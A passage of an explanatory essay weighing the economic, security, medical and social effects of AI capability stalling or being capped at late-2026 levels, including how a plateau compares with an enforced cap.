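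Change in the story is already faster than in reality. By fall 2026, its hiring for new office jobs has fallen by more than two-thirds, which is hard to reconcile with what Fairlie and Wu found that summer. The story also depends on models becoming more reliable and handling longer tasks after their intelligence stalls. Most of that would be enhancement, so a strict bound at the late-2026 level would prevent some of the story's job losses. Its addictive social network is more plausible under a bound, since it improves mainly by learning from its users and doesn't need a smarter model.

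The network also shows how a company could gain power without enhancement. During the 2028 election, it sells one candidate extremely persuasive personalized advertisements, while the same service fails without explanation for his opponent. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that people should be talking about the "enormous increase" in corporate power and monopoly. A bound might weaken the companies that make models, since rivals could catch up and drive down prices. It would do much less to weaken companies whose power comes from their audience, data or control of computing.

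### Attacks and bad decisions

Cyberattacks at the present level would also remain, and they would get cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful break-ins to a hardened test network had a median cost of $168. If that price fell by two-thirds each year, it would be about $2 after four years, and many more criminals could afford to attack many more targets.

Defenders would benefit from the bound too. A company could run the same model against its own software, fix the flaws it found, and expect most of those fixes to keep working, because attackers would never get a smarter model. Attackers could still search for longer, and plenty of hospital equipment runs on old software that nobody updates, but the list of flaws to fix would grow more slowly. This reasoning doesn't apply to biological weapons, because people's vulnerability to disease can't be fixed the way software can. In *A Medium Scenario*,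 the models never become good enough to help terrorists kill more than a handful of people with such weapons, but that is an assumption of the story, and nobody has established it for real models.

In another published story, AI that is worse than human experts leads to disaster. A property developer designs an apartment building by chatting with a bot instead of hiring an architect. The plans have no boiler room, the basement is in the wrong place for the pipes, and the apartments have permanent mold. The developer still makes a bigger profit than he would have with architects, so others copy him. Over the years, companies and governments dismiss experts in one field after another, including most air traffic controllers. Eventually an AI warning system mistakes escaped balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

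Its author thinks this is very unlikely, partly because the public distrusts technology companies and would demand regulation long before the end. The beginning of the story is much easier to believe. Ordinary competition doesn't correct the mistake, because the developer saves money and the residents live with the mold. Lawyers have already filed court documents citing cases that a chatbot had invented.

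Late-2026 models have weak judgment, as Epoch AI's staff found when they tried to hand over their own work. Without enhancement, a bounded model would keep that weakness. People would have to catch its errors, which they learn to do over years in junior jobs. If companies stop hiring juniors because AI does junior work, they will eventually run short of seniors who can check it. Under a bound, they couldn't hope for AI to improve enough by then to replace those seniors, as they can while capability is rising.

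### Cures and discoveries that would not come

The economic loss from a bound depends on how capable AI would otherwise have become. In Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, GDP is 8.3% higher by 2030, and in their extreme scenario it is 32% higher, compared with 1.6% when the gain per task stays fixed. Those differences overstate the loss from a bound, because the faster scenarios also assume wider adoption. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five office and professional workers are also unemployed. Acemoglu doubts that such capable systems are close, but agrees that very large gains from automation would need something near AGI.

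The loss to medicine is the hardest to judge, because nobody can say which diseases need a more capable model and which need only more work. Under a bound, researchers could still run huge numbers of existing models and build better specialized ones like AlphaFold. *A Medium Scenario* is optimistic, with medical progress three times as fast by 2035 and most cancers likely to be curable within another decade. But it expects other discoveries never to come, including mastery of physics and a complete halt to aging.

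In the first few years, the loss from a bound might be fairly small. Korinek and colleagues found that faster discovery raises labor productivity by well under 1% by 2030 even in their extreme scenario, because researchers still have to grow cells, build equipment and run trials. They think this is probably an underestimate, since their model leaves out some of the ways AI research speeds up AI itself. The loss would grow the longer the bound lasted. GDP is also a poor measure of it, since a cure for a rare disease adds almost nothing to national output, however much it helps the people who have the disease.

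### Time to adapt

A bound would give people time to plan. If the present pace continues, AI's time horizon will double 13 more times, a roughly 10,000-fold increase, before a student who starts a four-year degree today graduates. Nobody can sensibly tell her which skills will still be worth learning. If capability stayed fixed, she could look at what AI does badly and train for that.

Research on AI would also stay useful for longer. A trial of an AI tool in hospitals can take two years, and by the time the results come out, the hospitals have usually moved on to a different model. If capability were fixed, a 2028 finding about where a hospital's coding assistant makes mistakes would still apply in 2030, so the hospital could design its checks around it and regulators could base safety rules on it.

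After a few years with the same models, governments would also learn how much disruption those models cause once people have fully adopted them. Korinek and colleagues point out that the small effects on jobs so far could mean either that AI will never matter much to the economy or that its effects have only just begun. The first calls for little new policy, while the second might call for new ways of sharing income.

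### Living under a plateau or a cap

Most of this would happen whether the limit arose by itself or people imposed it, but daily life would differ in some ways.

Under a plateau, companies would keep spending on stronger models and get little for it. Investors who had paid for rapid growth would lose money, perhaps enough to cause a recession unrelated to what AI could do. Nobody could be sure the plateau was permanent, so a student choosing a degree would have less certainty about the future than it might seem. But access would be fairly equal. Open-weight developers would probably catch up within months, and then a hospital or a criminal could run a model about as good as anything a government or a bank had.

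A cap would have to be enforced. Under an agreement like MIRI's, most people would never meet an inspector, but a university that wanted to train a large model would need permission. The agreement would also ban some research, which would force scientists who do that work to leave their field and could slow the fall in AI prices.

Access would be less equal under a cap than under a plateau, because someone would have to decide on the exceptions. If a government let a few laboratories use stronger models for medicine or defense, those laboratories would have an advantage that no competitor could legally match. Companies and officials would lobby for exemptions, and some would cheat. A patient with an incurable disease would also see a cap differently from a plateau, in which no one knows how to build the model that might have found a cure. Someone may know how to build it under a cap but be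 forbidden to, and the patient's family can ask the government to change the law.

A cap can also end suddenly. A programmer who spends four years training as an electrician because AI can't yet do that work is relying on a limit that the next government could lift. If developers have saved up better methods in the meantime, AI could improve by several years' worth of progress at once, just as she qualifies.
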